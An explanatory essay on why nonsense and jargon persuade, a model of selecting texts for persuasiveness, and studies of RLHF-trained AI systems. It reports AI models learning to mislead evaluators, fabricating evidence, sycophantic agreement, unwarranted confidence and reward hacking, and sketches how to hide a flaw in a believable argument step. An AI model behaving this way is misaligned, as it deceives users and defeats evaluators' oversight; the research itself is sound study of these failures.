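Nonsense can impress people even when no author is named. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 279 students to rate statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Websites had generated the statements by putting vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences. The average rating was 2.6, and about 27% of the students had an average above 3 (fairly profound).

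The task may have encouraged this. The researchers told participants that they were interested in how people experience the profound, and asked them to think about what each statement might mean. Four of the five possible answers also meant that the statement had at least some depth.

A later experiment with 114 people added two kinds of meaningful sentence for comparison.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Average profundity |
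|---|---|---|
| Motivational quotation | A wet person does not fear the rain | 3.05 |
| Vague or meaningless statement | Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena | 2.72 |
| Ordinary statement | Newborn babies require constant attention | 1.44 |

The ordinary statements were obviously true but scored much lower than the nonsense, so people were not using "profound" to mean "true". The plain motivational quotations scored highest, so a sentence doesn't have to be obscure to seem deep.

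Pennycook and colleagues asked whether some people are generally generous with their ratings or specifically bad at noticing nonsense, and found signs of both. People who rated nonsense highly tended to rate the quotations highly too. But people who did better on a set of reasoning problems rated nonsense lower (a correlation of −0.33), while their ratings of the quotations showed no clear difference.

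The evidence for a specific ability to detect nonsense weakened when the researchers tested 232 more people. In the earlier experiment, skill on the reasoning problems correlated at 0.23 with how much higher people rated quotations than nonsense. In the later one, the correlation was 0.10 and could have been due to chance.

### Why obscure text does not lose credit

The conflict with fluency is smaller than it seems. Clear print has little reliable effect on judged truth. Repetition has a much stronger effect, but that doesn't imply that people distrust text that is hard to read. Their occasional preference for the harder text still needs an explanation.

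One possible explanation is that people defer to an author they presume to be an expert. This would explain why they find the same nonsense more credible from a scientist than from a guru. It also fits the fact that science graduates seemed unaffected by Eriksson's equation, since they had less need to rely on someone else's judgment. An equation may suggest that the author is an expert, so readers could defer even when the text names nobody.

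*You Understand, So I Understand* also found that people thought they understood a new scientific finding better when they were told that experts understood it, as in Sloman and Rabb's 2016 study. They believed more strongly that the finding was real and trusted its source more. This information had more influence when the finding came from a local newspaper than from an academic journal, perhaps because readers of a journal article already assume that experts understand it.

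Deferring in this way can be sensible. Suppose half of the abstracts sent to a conference describe good research, and that 30% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones contain an equation. Of 1,000 abstracts, 150 good ones and 100 poor ones will have equations. For a reader who can't follow the mathematics, an equation then raises the chance that an abstract is good from 50% to 60%. In Eriksson's experiment, the equation was added to an abstract chosen at random, so it was no evidence of quality. An equation would also be no evidence if poor abstracts contained one as often as good abstracts did.

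The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed another explanation, the "guru effect", in which readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", especially when they already respect the author. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* adds that a guru's incomprehensible statements can then raise the guru's standing, which would make the next statement seem even deeper.

There is less evidence that readers take difficulty as a sign of depth than there is for deference. Readers found plain quotations more profound than nonsense, and neuroscience raised ratings as much in everyday words as in technical ones. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but not complete ones, and it should have improved both if readers took difficulty as a sign of depth.

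A third possibility is that people find obscure text better without finding it truer. Eriksson asked participants to judge the quality of research, and Pennycook and colleagues asked them to judge profundity, whereas participants in most fluency experiments judge whether a statement is true. Irrelevant neuroscience also seems to raise readers' satisfaction more than their agreement. These results don't conflict with a link between ease of processing and perceived truth, because they concern a different judgment.

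This can't explain the scientist's advantage, since Hoogeveen and colleagues asked about credibility, which is much closer to truth. But both of their sources spoke nonsense, so the study shows that a trusted source makes obscure text more believable, not that obscurity makes text more believable. The evidence therefore favours two of the answers together: readers defer to apparent expertise when they can't check a text, and they give much of their credit for how good the text seems, whether or not they believe it more.

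Sperber's idea needs a more direct test. Researchers could present the same claim in clear or obscure words and attribute it to either a respected scientist or a stranger. If people merely defer to the scientist, the scientist's name should matter most when the words are obscure, but the obscure version should never be more convincing than the clear one. If Sperber is right, people should sometimes find the scientist's claim more convincing in obscure words than in clear ones.

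## What selection for persuasiveness would favour

An editor who tests ten headlines, a campaign that tries out slogans and a program that keeps the best-rated of many drafts all optimize for persuasiveness. If readers give higher ratings to texts with some irrelevant feature, such a process will keep more texts that have it, even if nobody intends to mislead.

### A simple model

Suppose a writer has n candidate texts. An evaluator scores each for persuasiveness, and the writer publishes the one with the highest score. The score combines the real quality of the reasoning, several irrelevant features, and noise such as the evaluator's mood:

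score = a × quality + b × fit with the reader's beliefs + c × jargon + e × noise

Each feature follows a bell curve across the candidates, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and varies independently of the others. A weight, such as a or b, is how many standard deviations the score rises when its feature rises by one standard deviation. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the score also has a standard deviation of 1.

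Under these assumptions, a text whose score is two standard deviations above average will on average be 2 × a above average in quality, 2 × b above average in fit, and so on. The winner's score is the highest of n draws from a bell curve, which gives a simple rule:

average gain on a feature = weight of the feature × expected maximum of n draws

The expected maximum of 100 draws is about 2.5. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest draws as 5.015, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half that distance above the mean. For 1,000 draws, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an expected maximum of 3.24.

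The table uses invented weights of 0.4 for quality, 0.6 for fit with the reader's beliefs and 0.1 for jargon. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Expected maximum | Gain in quality | Gain in fit with beliefs | Gain in jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 0.32 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 increases every gain by only 29%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found similarly slow growth when they optimized AI-written answers against learned preferences. Their results closely resembled choosing among independent draws from a bell curve, although they used a large AI model in place of human raters.

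How strongly selection favours a feature depends on how much the candidate texts differ in it, as well as on how strongly the reader responds to it. If all 100 texts defend the same conclusion, they may fit the reader's beliefs about equally well, and selection would then favour that fit only weakly, even if the reader is very sensitive to it. Psychological experiments measure the reader's response, but not how much the texts in a real pool vary.

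### When selection does harm

In the example, selecting for persuasiveness also improves the reasoning. The average winner out of 100 is 1.0 standard deviation above the average candidate in reasoning quality, which makes it better reasoned than about 84% of the candidates. Selecting directly for quality would increase the gain to 2.5 standard deviations.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses a case like this for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model, which predicts people's preferences, picks the one it rates highest. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the winner's advantage divides between them in proportion to their variances, which here are the squared weights. Quality accounts for 16% of the winning margin, fit with beliefs for 36%, jargon for 1% and noise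 for the other 47%. Quality's share is small, but the winner's quality keeps rising however large n gets.

So selection of this kind does harm mainly when the claim is false or the writer has no sound argument to offer. A more persuasive argument for a false claim misleads more people, even if the reasoning has improved. If the writer has no sound argument, selection may be unable to raise quality. When every candidate is of the same quality, selection improves fit with beliefs by 1.6 standard deviations instead of 1.5, and the winner differs from the others only in ways that have no bearing on whether the argument is good.

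Selection can also make the reasoning worse if quality is negatively correlated with other persuasive features. Suppose readers believe something false, so the arguments that fit their beliefs tend to be bad. With a correlation of −0.8 between quality and fit, the most persuasive of 100 arguments is 0.9 standard deviations above average in fit and 0.26 below average in quality. Selection lowers quality whenever the correlation is below −0.67, which is the weight of quality divided by the weight of fit, with the sign reversed.

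This depends on how much weight quality has, and on hard questions it may have very little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI system that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer made the system more persuasive only when people had been very confident of their first answer. A system that was always wrong persuaded people who never learned the correct answers 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. But Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people tend to get wrong (the average in a pretest was 47% correct with two options), so the truth often looked implausible. Quality probably matters more where intuition is a better guide,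 and in one of the neuroscience experiments it mattered far more than the irrelevant addition.

### Sound and flawed arguments at the top of the range

A small difference in how widely scores vary can matter more than the averages. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Correct answers may score better on average and still lose the race if incorrect ones vary more, because with enough candidates only the extremes count. With μ for the average score, σ for the spread, and the subscripts c and w for correct and wrong answers, the wrong ones catch up at roughly:

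n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If sound arguments score one point higher than flawed ones on average, with a spread of 1 for the sound and 1.5 for the flawed, the formula puts the crossing at about 7 candidates. This is a rough approximation. By direct calculation, if half of the candidates are flawed, the best flawed argument typically overtakes the best sound one at about 60 candidates. With a spread of 1.25 for the flawed arguments, that happens only at about 44,000. With the same readers judging, an editor choosing among ten headlines could therefore end up with a sound one, and a program choosing among a million drafts with a flawed one.

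Flawed arguments might vary more than sound ones, because they aren't limited by the facts and can include whatever appeals to the reader. This is a guess, and the variation would be worth measuring.

### Texts unlike any that researchers have tested

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which matter most here. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the simple model. In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

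The extremal kind limits what anyone can predict from the experiments on irrelevant features. Researchers typically add one sentence about the frontal lobes, or one equation. Adding a second sentence might raise ratings further, but adding ten might make readers give up. The effect of length seems to have a turning point like this. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people given a wrong answer by an AI system were most likely to avoid the mistake when the answer was of medium length, and did worse when it was shorter or longer. A study that compared only short and medium answers would have suggested that longer ones are safer.

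Best-of-n selection often shows a similar rise and fall. Gao and colleagues found that as selection got stronger, the score they treated as the truth first improved and then declined, and they think extremal failures were mainly responsible. That score came from a large AI model used in place of human judges. They point out that any mistakes by human judges would be an additional problem. Belief bias and irrelevant neuroscience produce such mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) compared the chosen answers with known correct ones. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the answer was chosen from 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

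True quality does not have to decline as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), much depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. Too much optimization is merely useless if such errors are rare, but harmful if they are common enough.

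### Why weak features still get used

Jargon accounts for only 1% of the winning margin in the example, and a writer who knew this might not bother with it. Selection still favours it because it has no drawback. That would change only if, for example, readers disliked jargon or it took up space that something better could fill.

Real preferences can be about this weak. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of people's choices between pairs of AI-written answers. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers may have differed in other ways too, but if the jargon was responsible and scores follow a bell curve, it raised an answer's score by about 0.16 standard deviations. In a pool of 100 candidates, half of them with jargon, the highest-scoring answer would then contain jargon about 60% of the time.

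Gains also accumulate if the writer produces 100 variations on the winner and selects again. After ten rounds, jargon would be 2.5 standard deviations above its starting point, provided each new batch varied as much as the first. Quality would rise too until the writer ran out of ways to improve the reasoning, and after that only the irrelevant features would keep increasing.

### What makes an effect exploitable

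Selection favours an effect only if it raises the score being optimized. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but harder to understand, so selection would favour it if readers rated satisfaction and remove it if they rated clarity. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to raise satisfaction more than agreement, so selection would favour it less if the score counted changed minds than if it measured satisfaction.

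An optimizer will pick up a feature that persuades its own evaluators, whether or not psychologists have confirmed the effect. Outsiders can use the replication record to judge how confidently to predict this. For brain images, it should rarely happen, since *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* counts two reviews and several other studies that failed to find the original effect.

The writer must also be able to control the feature. Some features take almost no effort to add. Studies cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon. Writers only partly control repetition, because they can restate a claim but usually can't decide what readers have already seen elsewhere. Repeating every claim may not work either, because repetition reliably makes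 statements seem truer only when people judge repeated and new statements together, according to evidence cited in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*.

Repetition's main strength is that it affects a wide range of readers and statements. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in readers who reject the message. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite studies that found the effect at different ages and even for highly implausible statements, though the evidence on extremely implausible ones is mixed.

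Fit with beliefs has the opposite problem, because what pleases one side annoys the other. Suppose a mixed panel scores each text, and fit loses as much with opponents as it gains with supporters. Its weight of 0.6 then falls to 0.3 if 75% of the panel is on one side, and to zero if the panel is evenly divided. Jargon, at 0.1, matters more than belief once the larger side has less than about 58% of the panel. We should therefore expect an optimizer to lean heavily on a reader's beliefs when it writes for one person at a time, and to rely more on features that few readers object to when it writes for everybody.

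Finally, an effect is more useful if it works on experts and lasts. Neuroscience specialists see through irrelevant neuroscience, so including it in a text for them should do little. But selection can favour a feature in every round even if its influence fades within a week, because evaluators usually score a text straight after reading it.

### Comparing the effects

The first four columns of the table summarize the experimental evidence. The last two are inferences from that evidence and from the model.

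| Effect | Outcome and size | Replication | Reach, expertise and time | Writer's control (inferred) | Expected use (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the reader's beliefs | Acceptance and rated strength; large | Strong | Reverses for readers with opposite views; skilled reasoners less swayed | High if the writer knows the reader and can choose the conclusion | Heavy for one reader or a like-minded group, light for a divided one |
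| Repetition | Judged truth; small to medium | Strong | Wide; shrinks with delay in the most direct test, and when readers judge truth at once | Good within a text, poor beyond it | Regular, mostly as restatement |
| Clear print | Judged truth; close to zero | Weak | Little known | Complete | Slight |
| Jargon in circular explanations | Satisfaction; modest | Several experiments, mostly by one team | Weaker after readers look for the missing step | Complete | Regular where the explanation has a gap |
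| Irrelevant neuroscience | Satisfaction and felt understanding; small, less for agreement | Good | Mostly non-specialists | Complete, but only on suitable topics | Regular on those topics |
| Brain images | Agreement; close to zero | Poor | Little known | Complete | Slight |
| Meaningless equation | Rated quality of research; small | None published | No clear effect on science graduates | Complete, but only in technical texts | Uncertain |
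| A scientist as the source | Credibility; moderate | One large study | Found in all 24 countries | Low, unless the writer invents a source | Moderate, where sources can vary |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Self-rated understanding; small to medium | Strong | Shrinks when people try to explain | Low, since it concerns the reader's own knowledge | Indirect: the writer can avoid prompting readers to explain |

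The strongest prediction is that an optimizer will tell readers what they already believe whenever it can vary the content and has information about the reader. The next strongest is that it will restate the main claim and fill gaps with technical language, because both take little effort and work on many kinds of reader. Colour contrast and brain images should hardly matter.

The list is incomplete, because an optimizer can also find features that these psychologists never studied. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site for comparing chatbots, found that bold text was one of the two most stable correlates of users' votes. False premises may be more effective than any feature of style. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training an AI system only on whether it persuaded led it to fabricate more claims, and *The Levers of Political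 Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that made AI systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

### Placing a flaw in a believable step

Belief bias should protect readers from arguments for extreme conclusions, since people are reluctant to accept such conclusions even when they follow from the premises. An optimizer that is free to choose its conclusion can get around this reluctance by choosing one closer to what readers already believe. If the conclusion is fixed, the optimizer can still change the steps that lead to it.

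People are much more likely to miss a flaw when it leads to a believable conclusion. In a longer argument, each step has its own conclusion, and the writer has some choice about which step contains the flaw.

Suppose a writer wants to convince people that caffeine should be illegal. One version of the argument goes:

1. All addictive drugs cause withdrawal symptoms. Caffeine causes withdrawal symptoms. Therefore, caffeine is an addictive drug.
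2. All addictive drugs should be illegal. Caffeine is an addictive drug. Therefore, caffeine should be illegal.

The first step is invalid in the same way as the argument about roses, because drugs that aren't addictive might also cause withdrawal symptoms. But many readers already think caffeine is addictive. The second step is valid.

Another version puts the flaw at the end:

1. All stimulants affect the brain. Caffeine is a stimulant. Therefore, caffeine affects the brain.
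2. All drugs that should be illegal affect the brain. Caffeine affects the brain. Therefore, caffeine should be illegal.

Now the first step is valid and the second is not, since plenty of harmless things affect the brain.

If readers accept a flawed step 60% of the time when its conclusion is believable and 20% of the time when it isn't, moving the flaw to a step with a believable conclusion triples the chance that readers will accept it. These rates are invented, but the difference between them is smaller than the one in the 1983 experiments.

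The advantage for the whole argument is smaller, because readers still have to accept that caffeine should be illegal. Suppose they judge each step separately, and accept a valid step 90% of the time when its conclusion is believable and 50% of the time when it isn't.

| Where the flaw is | First step accepted | Second step accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, believable conclusion | 60% | 50% | 30% |
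| Second step, unbelievable conclusion | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The better placement raises acceptance from 18% to 30%. But if the writer needs extra steps to reach a suitable place for the flaw, some readers will reject each one. If 90% of readers accept each extra step, five steps would reduce acceptance from 30% to just under 18%, cancelling the advantage.

If readers score drafts by how convincing they are, and the drafts have flaws in different places, those with flaws in believable steps will tend to score highest. This can happen without the writer planning it.

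The calculation applies results on single syllogisms to a chain of steps, but real readers may not judge each step separately. Someone who is sure that caffeine should be legal knows that the argument must have gone wrong somewhere. If she looks for the mistake, she could easily blame the premise she is most likely to dispute, that all addictive drugs should be illegal. She could then reject the conclusion and still think the argument had proved that caffeine is addictive.

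## What AI systems trained on human approval learn to write

Most chatbots are trained in a way that selects for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is therefore a real case for testing the predictions about selection for persuasiveness.

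### Wrong answers that convince more people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a language model's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

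For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

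| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false alarms as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases, while the model's answers became hardly any more accurate. The false alarm rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise.

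Greater leniency can't easily explain the first row. If half of the answers are correct, someone who accepts all of them is wrong 50% of the time. These evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so unless far fewer than half of the answers were correct, they must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They don't seem to have put in less effort either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

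After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In one example, it argued that redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds, and supported this with invented statistics about the benefits to national economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Figures about national economies are little evidence of publishers' income, so this resembles the effect of irrelevant science, but it is only one example.

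The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Being hard to read helped these programs win approval by hiding their faults, which is different from readers admiring a text because they can't understand it.

### Whether the training was realistic

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a serious criticism of the training setup. They examined the code and found that, during training for the reading task, the language model was given only the beginning of each story and the reward model was given none of it. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, its answer was no in about 88% of cases.

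The language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2, the original language model, with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With the reward from Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

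In a further run, the researchers shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so the improvement depended on access to the story. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so that pattern must have depended partly on the older model or on how they prompted it.

They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the model had seen an incomplete problem in about a third of cases and that a length limit might have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the model.

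Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that popular training software often shortens texts. They also said they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper did not mention the missing text, and think the flaws were more likely bugs.

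The results from human evaluators apply mainly to cases where the writer can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. They are much weaker evidence about training in which a correct answer is available and tends to earn a higher score. Nobody showed people the wrong answers that remained in the repaired experiment, so we don't know how often people would accept them. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Since wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. The model would mislead people slightly less often overall, but each mistake would be harder for them to catch.

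### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic answer flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. Such answers most closely match the prediction that an optimizer will produce claims that readers already believe.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They estimated how well features of an answer predicted which of two answers people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful answers.

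Newer evidence suggests a weaker preference for agreement that varies with the source of the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers in three datasets agreed with a claim the user had made. The grader had matched human labels about 92% of the time. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

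| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for correct factual claims | Gap for wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a good answer should agree with a correct claim. The exception is the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena for wrong claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena users voted on replies to their own messages. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose between answers as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. Belief bias or a wish to be right would produce a stronger preference for agreement among people judging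 replies to their own claims. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the 23.4-point gap is one of the more extreme results among many subgroups.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. This closely parallels how readers rate identical arguments as stronger when they agree with the conclusion.

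Reward models can learn this preference too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions they could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The 63% came from an older model that favoured the user's answer only 60% of the time when the user was right, so the suggestion may simply have made its scores less reliable. A newer model is a clearer example, because it favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong.

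Reward models don't always give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. For each of many factual questions, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared reward models' scores for 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

A system that has learned to agree with users may agree more when it knows more about them. Bhattacharjee's team tested 14 language models with and without a user profile placed just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation was with a different user, so the models weren't responding only to the current user's known views.

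### Length, confidence and formatting

People tend to rate longer AI answers higher, as they do padded explanations of psychological findings, but the strength of this preference varies by dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured it in three datasets of human preferences. Positive figures mean that people favoured the feature.

| Feature of the answer | MultiPref | General arena data | PRISM |
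|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length mattered more to people's ratings when the topic was controversial or the user's message was long. But all the features it measured together raised the explained share of the variation in ratings within a conversation only from 19.5% to 25.6%.

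Evaluators may also prefer longer answers because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward comes from real differences in content, and that reward levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

Fein and colleagues separated length from correctness by testing reward models on school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one when the correct solution was short (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). An older model preferred the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. We therefore can't assume that a recent system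 will write at length just because human evaluators like long answers.

Fein and colleagues found a more consistent preference for confidence. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers and left the rest unchanged. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at identifying it fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on these scores could learn to sound certain without good reason.

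This might reflect people's tendency to defer to apparent experts, since confidence can suggest expertise. That connection is a guess, because Fein and colleagues tested reward models rather than people, and the experiments on deference varied the source or the technical content, not confidence.

The parallel between formatting and processing fluency is weaker still. Bold text can help readers find the main points, while the fluency experiments varied how easy the words were to see. *What Wins a Vote?* also measured readability, but the most stable correlate of votes besides bold text was a varied vocabulary. Readers who mainly wanted easy text seem unlikely to favour that.

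These preferences are also hard to correct one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that length, agreement and expressed confidence are linked, so penalizing one can push a model toward another. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

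### What makes conversational AI persuasive

A user can approve of an answer without changing her mind, so systems trained to persuade might learn different habits from those trained on approval. The largest experiments on this are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. In the main conditions, they then discussed the statement with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

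Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and other techniques from persuasion research did less well, and appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was strong on average (0.76), but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

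Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion, and used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With openly available language models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of that gain. The reward model probably also selected for something else, but the experiment did not identify it.

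Selection added much less, about 0.6 points, when the replies came from leading commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which would give the reward model less to choose from.

Facts may not help every system equally. In a later comparison of commercial models, prompts that emphasized information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less persuasive.

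Making models more persuasive could make them considerably less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to emphasize facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Among the openly available models, using the reward model to choose replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

False claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. People had limited means of checking so many claims during a nine-minute conversation, so false claims may have persuaded them as well as true ones.

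These dense facts are not much like irrelevant neuroscience. Many of them may have been good reasons to change one's mind, and irrelevant neuroscience has little effect on agreement.

Information about the user added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point. The models had to argue for a fixed position, so they could adapt their reasons to the user's beliefs but not their conclusion, and adapting the reasons apparently gained them little. A system trained on approval can also change its conclusion, so we would expect it to become sycophantic. The small gain therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that an optimizer will rely heavily on a reader's beliefs.

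### Deceptive explanations and invalid logic

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the argument was valid, which most persuasion experiments don't do. It used explanations from GPT-3, an early language model. In the study, 589 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong and sometimes came with an explanation, and could revise their rating.

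Calling a false headline true without an explanation raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised belief by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered belief by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison.

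Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if, even when true, it would not establish the AI's verdict. When the AI called a false headline true, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid (p = 0.02). They conclude that some people noticed that the explanation didn't support the verdict, and that teaching logic could protect people from deception.

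The result for true headlines complicates this. If people discounted invalid explanations of why a true headline was false, they should have believed the headline more. Instead, estimated belief was 0.31 points lower, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The invalid explanations may have made people more doubtful of headlines in general, or they may have differed from the valid ones in topic or wording. The study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so there were probably about seven invalid explanations for false headlines. The study suggests that validity can matter to ordinary readers, but a larger set of explanations is needed to establish this.

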